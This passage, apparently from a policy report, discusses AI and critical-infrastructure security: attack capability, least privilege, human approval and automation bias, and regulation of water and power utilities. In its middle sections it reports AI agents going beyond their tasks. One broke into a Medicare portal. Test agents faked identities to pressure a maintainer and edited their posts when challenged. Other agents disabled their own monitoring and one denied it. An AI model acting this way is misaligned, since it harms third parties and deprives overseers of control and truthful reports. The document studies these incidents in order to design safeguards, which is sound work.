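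The counterargument is that real cases lag behind what the models can do. The Mexican intrusion took place in January 2026, when the best models averaged little more than one of the seven steps on AISI's industrial cyber range. The failure at the gateway is about what could be expected from those scores. By May, a model had completed all seven steps. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

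Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different attacks. Suppose an attacker wants to disrupt three particular power companies at once, as happened in Ukraine, and has to defeat one controller at each. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds 31 percent of the time, the average in *PLCBench*, all three will succeed about 3 percent of the time. At GPT 5.5's rate of 79 percent, all three will succeed about half the time.

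An attacker who will accept any waterworks as a target needs much less skill than one with a specific target. At a success rate of 1 in 20, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real plants have operators and mechanical limits, so the laboratory rates are probably too high for most of them. But a low success rate doesn't protect utilities as a group if attempts take little effort, and AI reduces that effort further.

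Attackers' lack of expertise therefore still gives some protection to a large grid, where causing a widespread blackout means coordinating many actions against automatic defences. It gives much less to a small utility with an internet-exposed controller and no float switch. Such a utility has good reason to disconnect the controller from the internet now, whichever side is right, because the attackers in Minnesota needed little expertise and perhaps no AI.

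The case for restricting the most capable models depends more on the unsettled question of whom they help. If they mainly save time for people who could already mount an attack, restrictions would slow those people somewhat. If they let people without industrial training stop a plant, restrictions would keep a much larger group from doing serious harm, at least until open-weight models caught up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that lag at four to seven months but gives no separate scores for the industrial range.

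### A test that would settle it

Researchers have tested the parts of an attack separately. AISI's newest range has good defences but no machinery, *PLCBench* has real controllers but no operators, and Booz Allen's laboratory had physical equipment but required a person's approval before anything moved. A more decisive test would start current models outside the office network of a complete replica plant, with working safety equipment and staff who respond as they normally would. It would measure hours of lost service, because that is what customers would notice.

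The test would also need human attackers, because the argument about expertise is mostly about people, and Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models in its latest test could help a person. Researchers could give the same plant and the same week to three groups: beginners with AI, beginners without it, and experienced control engineers without it. If the beginners with AI interrupted the service about as often as the engineers, expertise would no longer be much of a barrier. If they did little better than the beginners without AI, it would still be a substantial one.

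In a third possible outcome, even the engineers can't interrupt the service for long. The protection would then come from the plant's design and its staff, and better AI models might not change the result much. That would favour spending on equipment and drills over restricting models.

A real attack could answer part of the question sooner. If investigators recovered records showing that an AI model had chosen the commands that stopped a plant, that would prove AI can cause physical disruption. The absence of such a case is weaker evidence that it can't, because control networks often keep few logs and an attacker may run the model on a private computer that investigators never see.

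## Can permissions and human supervisors stop a harmful AI action?

An AI agent that a waterworks has installed to run its pumps already has a login, a connection to the controllers and permission to send commands, so it doesn't have to break in. A lack of expertise still holds back some intruders, but it doesn't protect the waterworks from the agent's mistakes. The waterworks has to rely on limits to the agent's access, the people who watch the agent, and any limits built into the machinery.

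People who disagree about where to put the main barrier also disagree about how reliable permissions and human supervision are. Those who would use AI in operations under strict conditions rely on permissions and human approval to keep it safe. Engineers who would rather keep control systems out of AI's reach expect supervision to fail eventually. If supervision often fails, AI is acceptable only where automatic limits can contain it.

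### Only the access the task needs

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. The agent that a waterworks asked to cut its pump's electricity bill needed to read tank levels and electricity prices, and to start and stop one pump. It didn't need permission to change alarm thresholds, and without that permission it couldn't have lowered the threshold of the alarm that kept interrupting its schedule.

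Least privilege also separates permission to read data from permission to send commands. The AI service described earlier, which only predicts pump failures, can give bad advice, but someone else has to act on it.

Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits, because the agent may ignore or misread an instruction not to change alarm thresholds. Many old controllers can't do this, so the utility would need a gateway in front of them that rejects everything outside the agent's permissions.

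Even a strict gateway of this kind can let through a harmful command. An agent with permission to start and stop a pump could stop it when the town's tank is nearly empty, or start and stop it 40 times an hour and burn out the motor. The gateway could prevent both by allowing no more than four starts an hour and refusing to stop the pump when the tank is low, but it would then be enforcing automatic limits on the process as well as checking permissions.

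### The Medicare breach

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved agents that went well beyond their tasks. Neither agent was working on infrastructure.

On 19 June, an agent inside OpenAI that was researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

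The known harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, though investigations were continuing (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

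Nobody stopped the agent, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document the breach, after a review of billions of past runs. The company waited almost another month before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

The Australian government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had disclosed the breach too slowly and in the wrong way, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. In November, Australia announced plans to create an AI safety regulator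 and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026).

Faster reporting would help other organisations prepare, but it would come too late for an operator with only minutes to stop a tank overflowing. The review of old systems is closer to prevention, since repairing a weakness protects against any intruder, human or AI. Services Australia had never given the agent permission to read internal files, but the portal's software failed to enforce that restriction. A water controller with no password would have had even less protection.

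### The UK testing incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that also tried to deceive people. Between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, some agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

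In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, though agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. The incident therefore gives little idea of how often a commercial agent at a utility would do anything similar.

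The incident is a good argument for least privilege. The agents had internet access to download tools, and a short list of approved download sites might have been enough for that. An alert about unusual data transfers exposed the activity, and staff contained it within about an hour, but it had already gone on for days. AISI is now adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

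### Approvals and logs that the agent can't touch

The maintainer's refusal is the best evidence from either incident that human approval can work. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The fake identities also show that an agent may be able to get around any rule that requires a second opinion by supplying that opinion itself.

A control room can prevent an AI agent from approving its own commands by having a second person approve them on a computer the agent can't reach, using their own login. The screen should show readings taken directly from the sensors, because an agent that has misjudged a tank's level will also describe it wrongly. Each approval should cover one exact command and expire within minutes, before the tank level that justified it has changed much.

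The utility also needs a record that the agent can't edit, because an agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence. When someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's test, it altered its earlier posts to make them look harmless. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

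A safer design sends each log entry over a one-way link to a separate computer, where entries can be added but not changed. CISA and its partners want the log to include times, inputs and outputs. The log won't stop a harmful command, but it helps staff undo one. It also shows when supervisors approve commands too quickly to check them, such as 200 in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each.

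### How much time a supervisor has

Requiring human approval delays a command. That delay is acceptable for a change to next week's pumping schedule, but not for releasing reserve power when grid frequency falls, because grid faults can spread within seconds. For decisions that fast, people can only approve a rule in advance, such as how much power the software may release and at what grid frequency.

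Tanks and traffic leave more time to respond. In the earlier example of an intruder who cut the green light to 15 seconds, the queue grew by 500 cars an hour in each lane, or about eight a minute. If an engineer restored the old timing after ten minutes, about 80 cars would be waiting in each lane, which would be a nuisance, but the queue would clear.

An operator can prevent an overflow only if the tank has enough room left when the error occurs. The earlier tank fills at 2 percent a minute, and its valve takes three minutes to close. If an AI system wrongly opens the valve, and the operator takes five minutes to notice and three to work out what happened, the tank fills for 11 minutes and the level rises by 22 percentage points. A tank that was 70 percent full peaks at 92 percent, while one that was 85 percent full overflows.

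### Do people catch bad advice?

All of this assumes the supervisor recognises a bad command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow its advice when it is wrong.

Researchers have studied operators in simulated control rooms, but less often with AI that gives wrong advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided participants into four groups of 23 in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had no system for sorting alarms by importance, and another had AI support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar simulator to compare people with and without an AI suggestion box. The AI identified the cause of a predicted failure before the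 alarm sounded, and participants had to acknowledge a suggestion they agreed with before following it.

These experiments are mainly about how much AI helps. The participants in *Managing the unexpected* were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, so they may differ from operators who have worked at one plant for 20 years. In older simulations of process control, automated aids improved performance and reduced workload, but also led people to check less.

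The clearest numbers on wrong advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
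|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Reading a mammogram isn't much like running a pump, and an operator can often check a command against a second sensor. But staying alert is probably harder in a control room. The radiologists received wrong advice in almost a third of the later cases, whereas a good industrial system might go months without a serious error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that both experts and novices monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. In one study it cites, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

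However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The four that found no bias all gave experts a task from their own field. An operator who would be held accountable for a flood has more reason to read carefully than a Mechanical Turk worker does.

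The radiologists were experts too, so motivation and training probably reduce the bias without removing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when this took extra work. If approving a command takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, a tired supervisor will approve commands that should be rejected.

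### 200 commands a day

Suppose an AI system at a waterworks issues 200 commands a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That is one harmful command every five days on average. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them still lets one through every 25 days.

If a second reviewer is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, only one harmful command gets through every 125 days. But both reviewers probably had the same training and look at the same screen, so a command that fooled the first is likely to fool the second. If the second catches only 20 percent of what the first missed, one gets through about every 31 days, six days longer than with a single reviewer.

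Two reviewers may also do worse than this because each relies on the other. In a laboratory simulation of chemical-plant work, people who believed a colleague was watching the same automated process checked it less often than people working alone. In a related experiment, two people together made no more checks, statistically, than one person alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. Telling people they would receive feedback on their own checking seemed to help, and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) investigated that remedy in two further experiments.

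An automatic limit could stop more harmful commands than the second reviewer, who can get tired or defer to others. The last two rows of this table assume a limit that blocks 90 percent of harmful commands before a person sees them.

| Checks on each command | Average time between harmful commands that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5 days |
| One reviewer who catches 80 percent | 25 days |
| One reviewer who catches 45 percent | 9 days |
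| Two reviewers with unrelated mistakes | 125 days |
| Two reviewers, the second catching 20 percent of the first's misses | 31 days |
| Automatic limit, then a reviewer who catches 80 percent | 250 days |
| Automatic limit, then a reviewer who catches 20 percent | 62 days |

The 45 percent figure is roughly how often the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating despite wrong advice. The last row is included because the commands that pass an automatic limit may be the subtle ones, which people also find hardest to spot. Even in that case, the limit combined with one poor reviewer does twice as well as two reviewers who miss the same things.

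At two minutes each, reviewing 200 commands takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good commands, that is four a day, or about 25 for every harmful command caught. A manager who sees those figures may well ask the reviewer to be less strict.

### What can rest on human approval

Human approval works best when decisions are few, allow time for review and are easy to check against other evidence. An engineer scheduling a maintenance outage, for example, has hours to study the decision and can reverse it the next morning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers grid operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves them in full control. Choosing between plans probably makes an operator think harder than approving a single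 recommendation.

Fast or dangerous actions need limits that work even when nobody is paying attention. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists limits that an agent for power grids must respect, including those on voltage and line temperature. Separate software can check each proposed action against these limits before a person sees it, and a backup controller or float switch can step in if both miss a problem.

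| Action | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Planning a maintenance outage or next week's pumping | Human approval |
| Changing a set point or the timing of traffic lights | Human approval, within automatic limits |
| Balancing a grid or stopping a tank from overflowing | Automatic limits that people have approved in advance |
| Changing alarm thresholds, safety settings, logs or the agent's own permissions | No access for the agent |

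Supervised AI can still do a good deal of useful work, but less than its supporters hope. The largest savings often come from frequent, fast adjustments, where human approval adds little protection. The engineers are right that a simpler safeguard has to back up the supervisor. They have less reason to object to an AI system that drafts an outage plan for a person to check.

### A trial with rare mistakes

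A trial could measure how many harmful commands working operators catch. The operators would work full shifts in a realistic simulator with an AI system that sends 200 commands a day. Researchers would plant a harmful command about every five days without warning the operators. Some operators would work alone and some in pairs, with or without individual feedback. Others would work alone with an automatic limit in place. Researchers would count the harmful commands caught, the good ones rejected, and the minutes the process spent outside its safe range.

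The harmful commands have to be rare, or the operators will be more alert than they would be at work. Estimating a catch rate of 80 percent to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 harmful commands. At one every five days, that means 300 days of reviewing for each arrangement. Thirty operators could do that in ten days each, though differences between operators would make the estimate less precise.

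A utility could collect similar data more cheaply during normal work by adding fake harmful commands to the approval queue and using a separate device to block every one. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by showing them X-ray images of weapons that aren't in the bag. Operators would get regular feedback, and the utility would learn how often they catch harmful commands. If they caught well over 80 percent of these rare commands, utilities could safely leave more decisions to human approval. If they did no better than the radiologists, a utility would be wise to let an agent send only commands that the utility's automatic limits could make harmless.

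## Must the safeguards be law, and can small operators meet them?

No federal law requires American water utilities to take their controllers off the internet or to put automatic limits on an AI agent's control of their pumps. CISA advises utilities to disconnect exposed controllers, but its advice is not binding.

Those who want binding duties argue that a utility's owner doesn't bear the full cost when the service fails. Others prefer cooperation, arguing that rules lag behind technology and burden small utilities most.

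### Who pays when the water stops

Suppose a private water company can cut its yearly risk of a serious outage from 5 percent to 1 percent by spending $40,000 a year on security. An outage would cost the company $200,000 in repairs and lost sales, and local households and businesses $3 million. On average, the spending saves the company $8,000 a year, which makes it look like a bad investment, but saves the households and businesses $120,000. A legal duty with a large enough fine would give the company a reason to spend the money.

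The argument applies better to private companies than to towns. Towns own many American waterworks, and their voters are also the customers, who already suffer most of the harm from an outage. These towns are more likely to lack money and skilled staff than a reason to act, and residents would pay any fine through their water bills.

Supporters of binding duties can also point out that years of advice have done little to reduce the number of industrial devices online. Pendleton and colleagues observe that few guardrails have emerged for AI in infrastructure, and they mention "antiregulation reflexes" in the United States.

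### The case for cooperation

Any rule in the EU AI Act that named particular models or methods would have been out of date before it applied. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its duties for AI in infrastructure start in December 2027. In 2026 alone, AI models went from barely starting to completing the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial system.

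But the weaknesses that attackers use change much more slowly. A 2010 rule against default passwords would still have protected water utilities in July 2026.

Whether small utilities can afford the safeguards is a harder question. Suppose basic monitoring and a part-time specialist cost $60,000 a year. A utility with 1,000 customers would have to charge each of them $60 a year, while one with 100,000 customers could spend ten times as much and charge each of them $6.

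Paperwork adds to the burden. A utility may have to report a single cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). During an attack, the person filing those reports at a small waterworks may also have to run the pumps by hand. Operators may also be slower to admit a weakness to an agency that can fine them for it.

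### What the binding rules cover

| Rule | Who must comply | Highest fine | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive | Medium and large operators in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and water | €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Most operators with fewer than 50 staff |
| EU's critical entities directive | Operators that a national government names as critical | Each country decides | Cybersecurity, which it leaves to NIS2 |
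| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | AI with no safety function |
| North American grid reliability standards | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid | More than $1 million per violation per day | Most local power lines |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Owners and operators of listed kinds of asset | Civil fines, mostly under A$1 million | Water networks with fewer than 100,000 connections |
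| Britain's 2018 network security regulations | Large operators of essential services | £17 million | Water suppliers serving fewer than 200,000 people |

The size limits spare small operators the cost of compliance, but they also leave out many of the places with the fewest defences. In July 2026, attackers reached the controls of the waterworks in Braham, Minnesota. A waterworks like Braham's would probably fall below the threshold in Europe, Australia and Britain.

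NIS2 requires ten kinds of security measure, including backups, access controls and checks on suppliers. An operator must give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Its managers must approve the security measures and can be personally liable for failures. Governments can apply the rules to a smaller operator if its failure could seriously affect public safety.

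Each EU country has to write a directive into national law before it comes into force there. The deadline for NIS2 was October 2024. Seven months later, the Commission formally warned 19 countries that they hadn't finished.

The critical entities directive covers physical and human threats such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical operators, who then have ten months to put protective measures in place, so many of the duties will not apply until 2027. Any operator named as critical also comes under NIS2, whatever its size, so a government worried about a small waterworks can bring it under NIS2 by naming it.

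Australia requires operators of many critical assets to maintain a risk management programme and to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. As a last resort, the government can direct the response to an attack.

### The EU AI Act and the pump

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst pipe would count, but a chatbot that answers questions about bills would not.

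It is less clear whether an AI system that schedules pumps to save electricity is a safety component. It is meant to save money, but if it empties the tank, people lose their water. The act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so the answer may depend on what else protects the tank. If a separate float switch and a simple controller protect it, the supplier has a better argument that its AI is not a safety component. That would give suppliers a useful incentive to include such devices.

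The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and build in automatic logging. If a failure causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier has two days to report it. The utility must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The act also requires human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The utility must assign people with the training and authority to oversee it.

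Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice often misled even expert radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The act requires systems to be robust but mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve this. For a tank that can overflow within minutes, the law therefore relies more on the supervisor than on the automatic limit, when it should probably do the opposite.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The delay gives suppliers time to develop the technical standards they need to show that they comply. It also gives utilities another 16 months to install systems under the old rules. The act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, so exempt systems could too.

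### US states

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) is the closest any state has come to a law on AI that runs infrastructure. Anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's AI framework. Deployers can write the policy after the system is running, and the act sets no specific penalty for failing to write one. An early version of the bill would also have required a way to switch off the AI and return to human control. Most of the act limits the state's power to restrict private computing.

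New York has gone further, using its existing powers over utilities. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water companies, including Con Edison and National Grid, to list every use of AI in their operations. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), the companies had until 16 November to describe each system, its purpose and how closely people supervise it. They also had to disclose how they test AI before using it and how staff can override it.

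The order doesn't tell the companies to change anything, and a member of the commission's staff called it "step zero". An inventory also goes out of date, since a supplier could update a model in December and change what it does, leaving November's description wrong. The commission's chair said companies would file twice a year, but the order doesn't require this. Arizona's regulator opened a similar inquiry in March and held a workshop in October, but is still gathering information.

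These inquiries could still help small operators a good deal. If a dozen large companies have to explain how they supervise a supplier's AI, the supplier has to produce the answers, and a town that buys the same product can ask for them.

### What Washington asks for

The federal approach to AI in infrastructure is mostly voluntary. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a nonbinding framework that divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under it, cloud companies should vet customers and watch for suspicious activity, and developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. Operators should account for AI in their cybersecurity, tell the public how they use AI, and report problems to developers. The framework is useful for settling these responsibilities before an accident.

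The current administration has also favoured cooperation. A March 2025 executive order encourages states, local governments and individuals to invest in preparing for cyberattacks and other hazards (Rubin 2025, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments*). The White House's cyber strategy calls for "unprecedented coordination across government and private sectors" (quoted in Fortress Information Security, *America's Cyber Strategy Just Raised the Stakes for Critical Infrastructure Security*). Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July 2026, may get fixes to utilities sooner, but many plants will still wait for a maintenance outage to install them.

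Cooperation with government depends on agencies having enough staff. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes CISA as rebuilding after staffing cuts and planning to review its services over a year. In late November, the White House announced what it called a "whole-of-government" effort to protect critical infrastructure (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

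Arcand (2026) reports in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* that CISA is dropping limits on hiring and plans to add 200 "mission-critical" staff, then at least 400 more. The Justice Department and the FBI were due to announce a new cyber defence initiative, a follow-up to an earlier list of ten steps that organisations can take to protect themselves. None of the measures Arcand lists would place a duty on utilities. The measures could restore some of the help that utilities had lost, but a later budget could remove it again.

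### 152,000 water systems

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, and they often lack defences against attackers, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The figure includes campsites and schools with their own wells. About 50,000 systems serve the same residents all year, and roughly four in five of those serve 3,300 people or fewer.

Rural water systems are severely short of money and usually have no security specialist, as Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*. Their equipment is often old and insecure. In a town with two or three water workers, nobody may have time to read a federal security guide, let alone find out which supplier left a cellular modem on a pump.

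A 2018 federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so. The law leaves out most small systems and doesn't require a utility to repair the weaknesses it finds. In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of the law, and that some still used default passwords.

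The EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, which take place every few years and focus mainly on sanitary problems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its authority and skipped the proper process for making a rule. A federal court paused the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

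The objection about cost was partly valid, because a state inspector who knows about wells and chlorine may know little about controllers. But a visiting inspector could have asked two questions that cover much of what went wrong in July 2026: whether anyone could reach a pump's controller from the internet, and whether the controller had a default password.

### What help has arrived

After the attacks, federal and state lawmakers proposed new money for water security, although experts warned that the systems remained vulnerable (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*). In August, New York awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects (Heyward, 2026, *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*), an average of about $59,000 each. The state had announced cybersecurity standards for drinking water and wastewater systems in March, which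 officials called the first in the nation, so its utilities had both new requirements and some money to meet them. In September, Illinois lawmakers were working on stronger rules of their own (Shea, 2026, *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities*).

Much of the direct help has come from outside government. In August, the National Rural Water Association and a volunteer group called DEF CON Franklin launched the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise the utilities' staff. By late November it was working in 26 states. Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reports that the centre needs donations and that DEF CON Franklin's founder said the federal government would eventually have to step in.

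In October, Dragos, the SANS Institute and the consulting firm Accenture set up a foundation with about $10 million in money and services. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that the foundation will give up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities free security tools, help installing them, and training. Any American utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, a group the founders say includes 97 percent of utilities. Participants can stay in the programme indefinitely.

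The money averages $20,000 per utility. Even if all 500 places went to water utilities, it would reach only about one in 300 of the country's public water systems. Accenture says the money will support services that more than 100 million Americans rely on. That figure probably describes a much larger group of eligible utilities, because the first 500 alone would have to serve an average of at least 200,000 people each.

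The foundation's founders also have a commercial interest. *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Accenture agreed in June to buy a majority stake in Dragos. A utility that learns to rely on Dragos's free tools may later buy others from the company. That doesn't make the free tools less useful, but a small utility could reasonably ask what would happen to its monitoring if the companies' priorities changed. An intrusion detection tool is also of limited use to a town with nobody on duty at night to respond.

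### Two bills for water

Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) compares two proposals in Congress for binding cybersecurity rules for water systems. The Water Cyber Shield Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 13 August, would let the EPA write tiered standards, inspect utilities and order them to fix serious weaknesses. It would also extend federal incident reporting to state and locally owned systems, which are currently exempt. States with enough capacity could take the lead in enforcement.

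The Senate bill would add $300 million a year for cybersecurity to two existing water funds. That is about $2,000 a year for each of the 152,000 water systems if divided evenly. The money would achieve more if it went mainly to small community systems with exposed controllers.

Under the other bill, H.R. 2594, an organisation made up largely of water utilities would write and enforce the requirements, and the EPA would approve them. The bill is modelled on how the power grid is regulated. The American Water Works Association, which fought the EPA's inspection requirement, supports this approach. The industry therefore objects partly to who writes the rules, and less to having rules at all.

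Utilities would know better than a federal agency which measures could interrupt a treatment process. They would also have an interest in keeping the requirements light, and large utilities could spare more staff to write them. By the end of August, neither bill had received a hearing, though H.R. 2594 had been in committee since April 2025.

### Did rules make the power grid safer?

Congress created the legal basis for the grid's reliability standards in 2005, after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and a federal regulator approves them for the United States. Companies must sort their systems by how much harm a failure would cause, and the strictest rules apply to the most important ones. Companies must also put electronic barriers around their control systems,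 check for security updates at least every 35 days, train staff and test their recovery plans.

A controller that anyone could reach from the internet with a default password would break these rules at an important grid control centre, but it breaks none at most waterworks. By the end of 2025, no publicly known cyberattack had cut off customers' power through the North American high-voltage grid. In recent years, however, attacks have forced dozens of water utilities to take systems offline, operate manually or suspend billing and other customer services, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026).

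This is suggestive, but the standards are only one difference between the two sectors. Grid companies are also larger and richer, staff their control rooms around the clock, and run a network designed to survive the loss of a line. Attackers may have chosen waterworks because they were easier targets. The government doesn't treat the grid's security as settled. On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over the high-voltage power system, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

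There is better evidence that rules change what companies record and repair. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a company for 127 violations of the security standards. The case shows that auditors were finding faults, some of them serious, but also that a company can accumulate many faults while the rules are in force. The violations that the EPA found at water utilities suggest that many operators won't even do the paperwork unless they are audited.

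Incident counts can't yet settle the matter. For July 2026 alone, officials published figures for states with reported incidents, for exposed systems that attackers targeted, and for affected systems in Minnesota. Ampyx Cyber points out that these measure different things and that nobody has published a complete count. A new reporting law would at first make the counts harder to interpret, because known incidents would rise even if attacks did not.

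Exposed controllers are easier to count. The 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, so researchers could compare systems just above that threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. If the larger systems had clearly fewer controllers online, the requirement would probably explain part of the difference. Comparing New York with its neighbours, before and after the new standards, could test a stronger rule. Censys couldn't tell whether new rules explain the fall in Europe's share of exposed hosts.

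### A short list for small utilities

The evidence is too thin to justify imposing the full grid standards on a town of 1,000 people. There is a stronger case for a much shorter list of requirements, because attackers have already exploited the weaknesses it would fix. The law could reasonably require a small utility to take its controllers off the public internet, replace default passwords, keep an offline copy of its control programs, and practise running by hand once a year. A utility that uses AI to control equipment would also need a simple device that limits what the AI can do. For towns that can't manage this themselves, a state could send a technician, which would help more than fining them.

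Governments can also put the duty on manufacturers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products sold from December 2027 to have secure default settings and receive security updates. A town that buys a new controller then gets some protection without hiring anyone. But a waterworks may keep its current controller for another ten or fifteen years, so the equipment now in use will still need work.

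### Rules for the behavioural route

Most of these laws would do little about an attack that steers users. An attacker can send a false discount to a million households without entering the grid company's network, and every controller may comply with NIS2 and the reliability standards while the local lines overload. The reliability standards also mostly exclude those local lines, which failed in the London simulation.

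The EU's critical entities directive comes closer, because operators must consider many kinds of hostile human threat. A grid company could include a disinformation campaign in its assessment and test whether its lines would cope. The AI Act bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a ban won't deter someone who already wants to cause a blackout.

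For roads, Europe's most relevant law is the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce certain serious risks, including those to public security. The European Commission lists Google Maps as one of these platforms. It could ask how Google detects fake traffic jams, and fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act. Smaller navigation apps have no such duty, though a false alert on one could still fill a side road with traffic.

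Energy regulators may have more influence than security agencies over defences against the false discount, because they decide how much a grid company may charge its customers for spare capacity in local lines. A regulator could require the company to simulate a sudden evening surge in demand, then let it charge customers for strengthening the lines that fail in the simulation.
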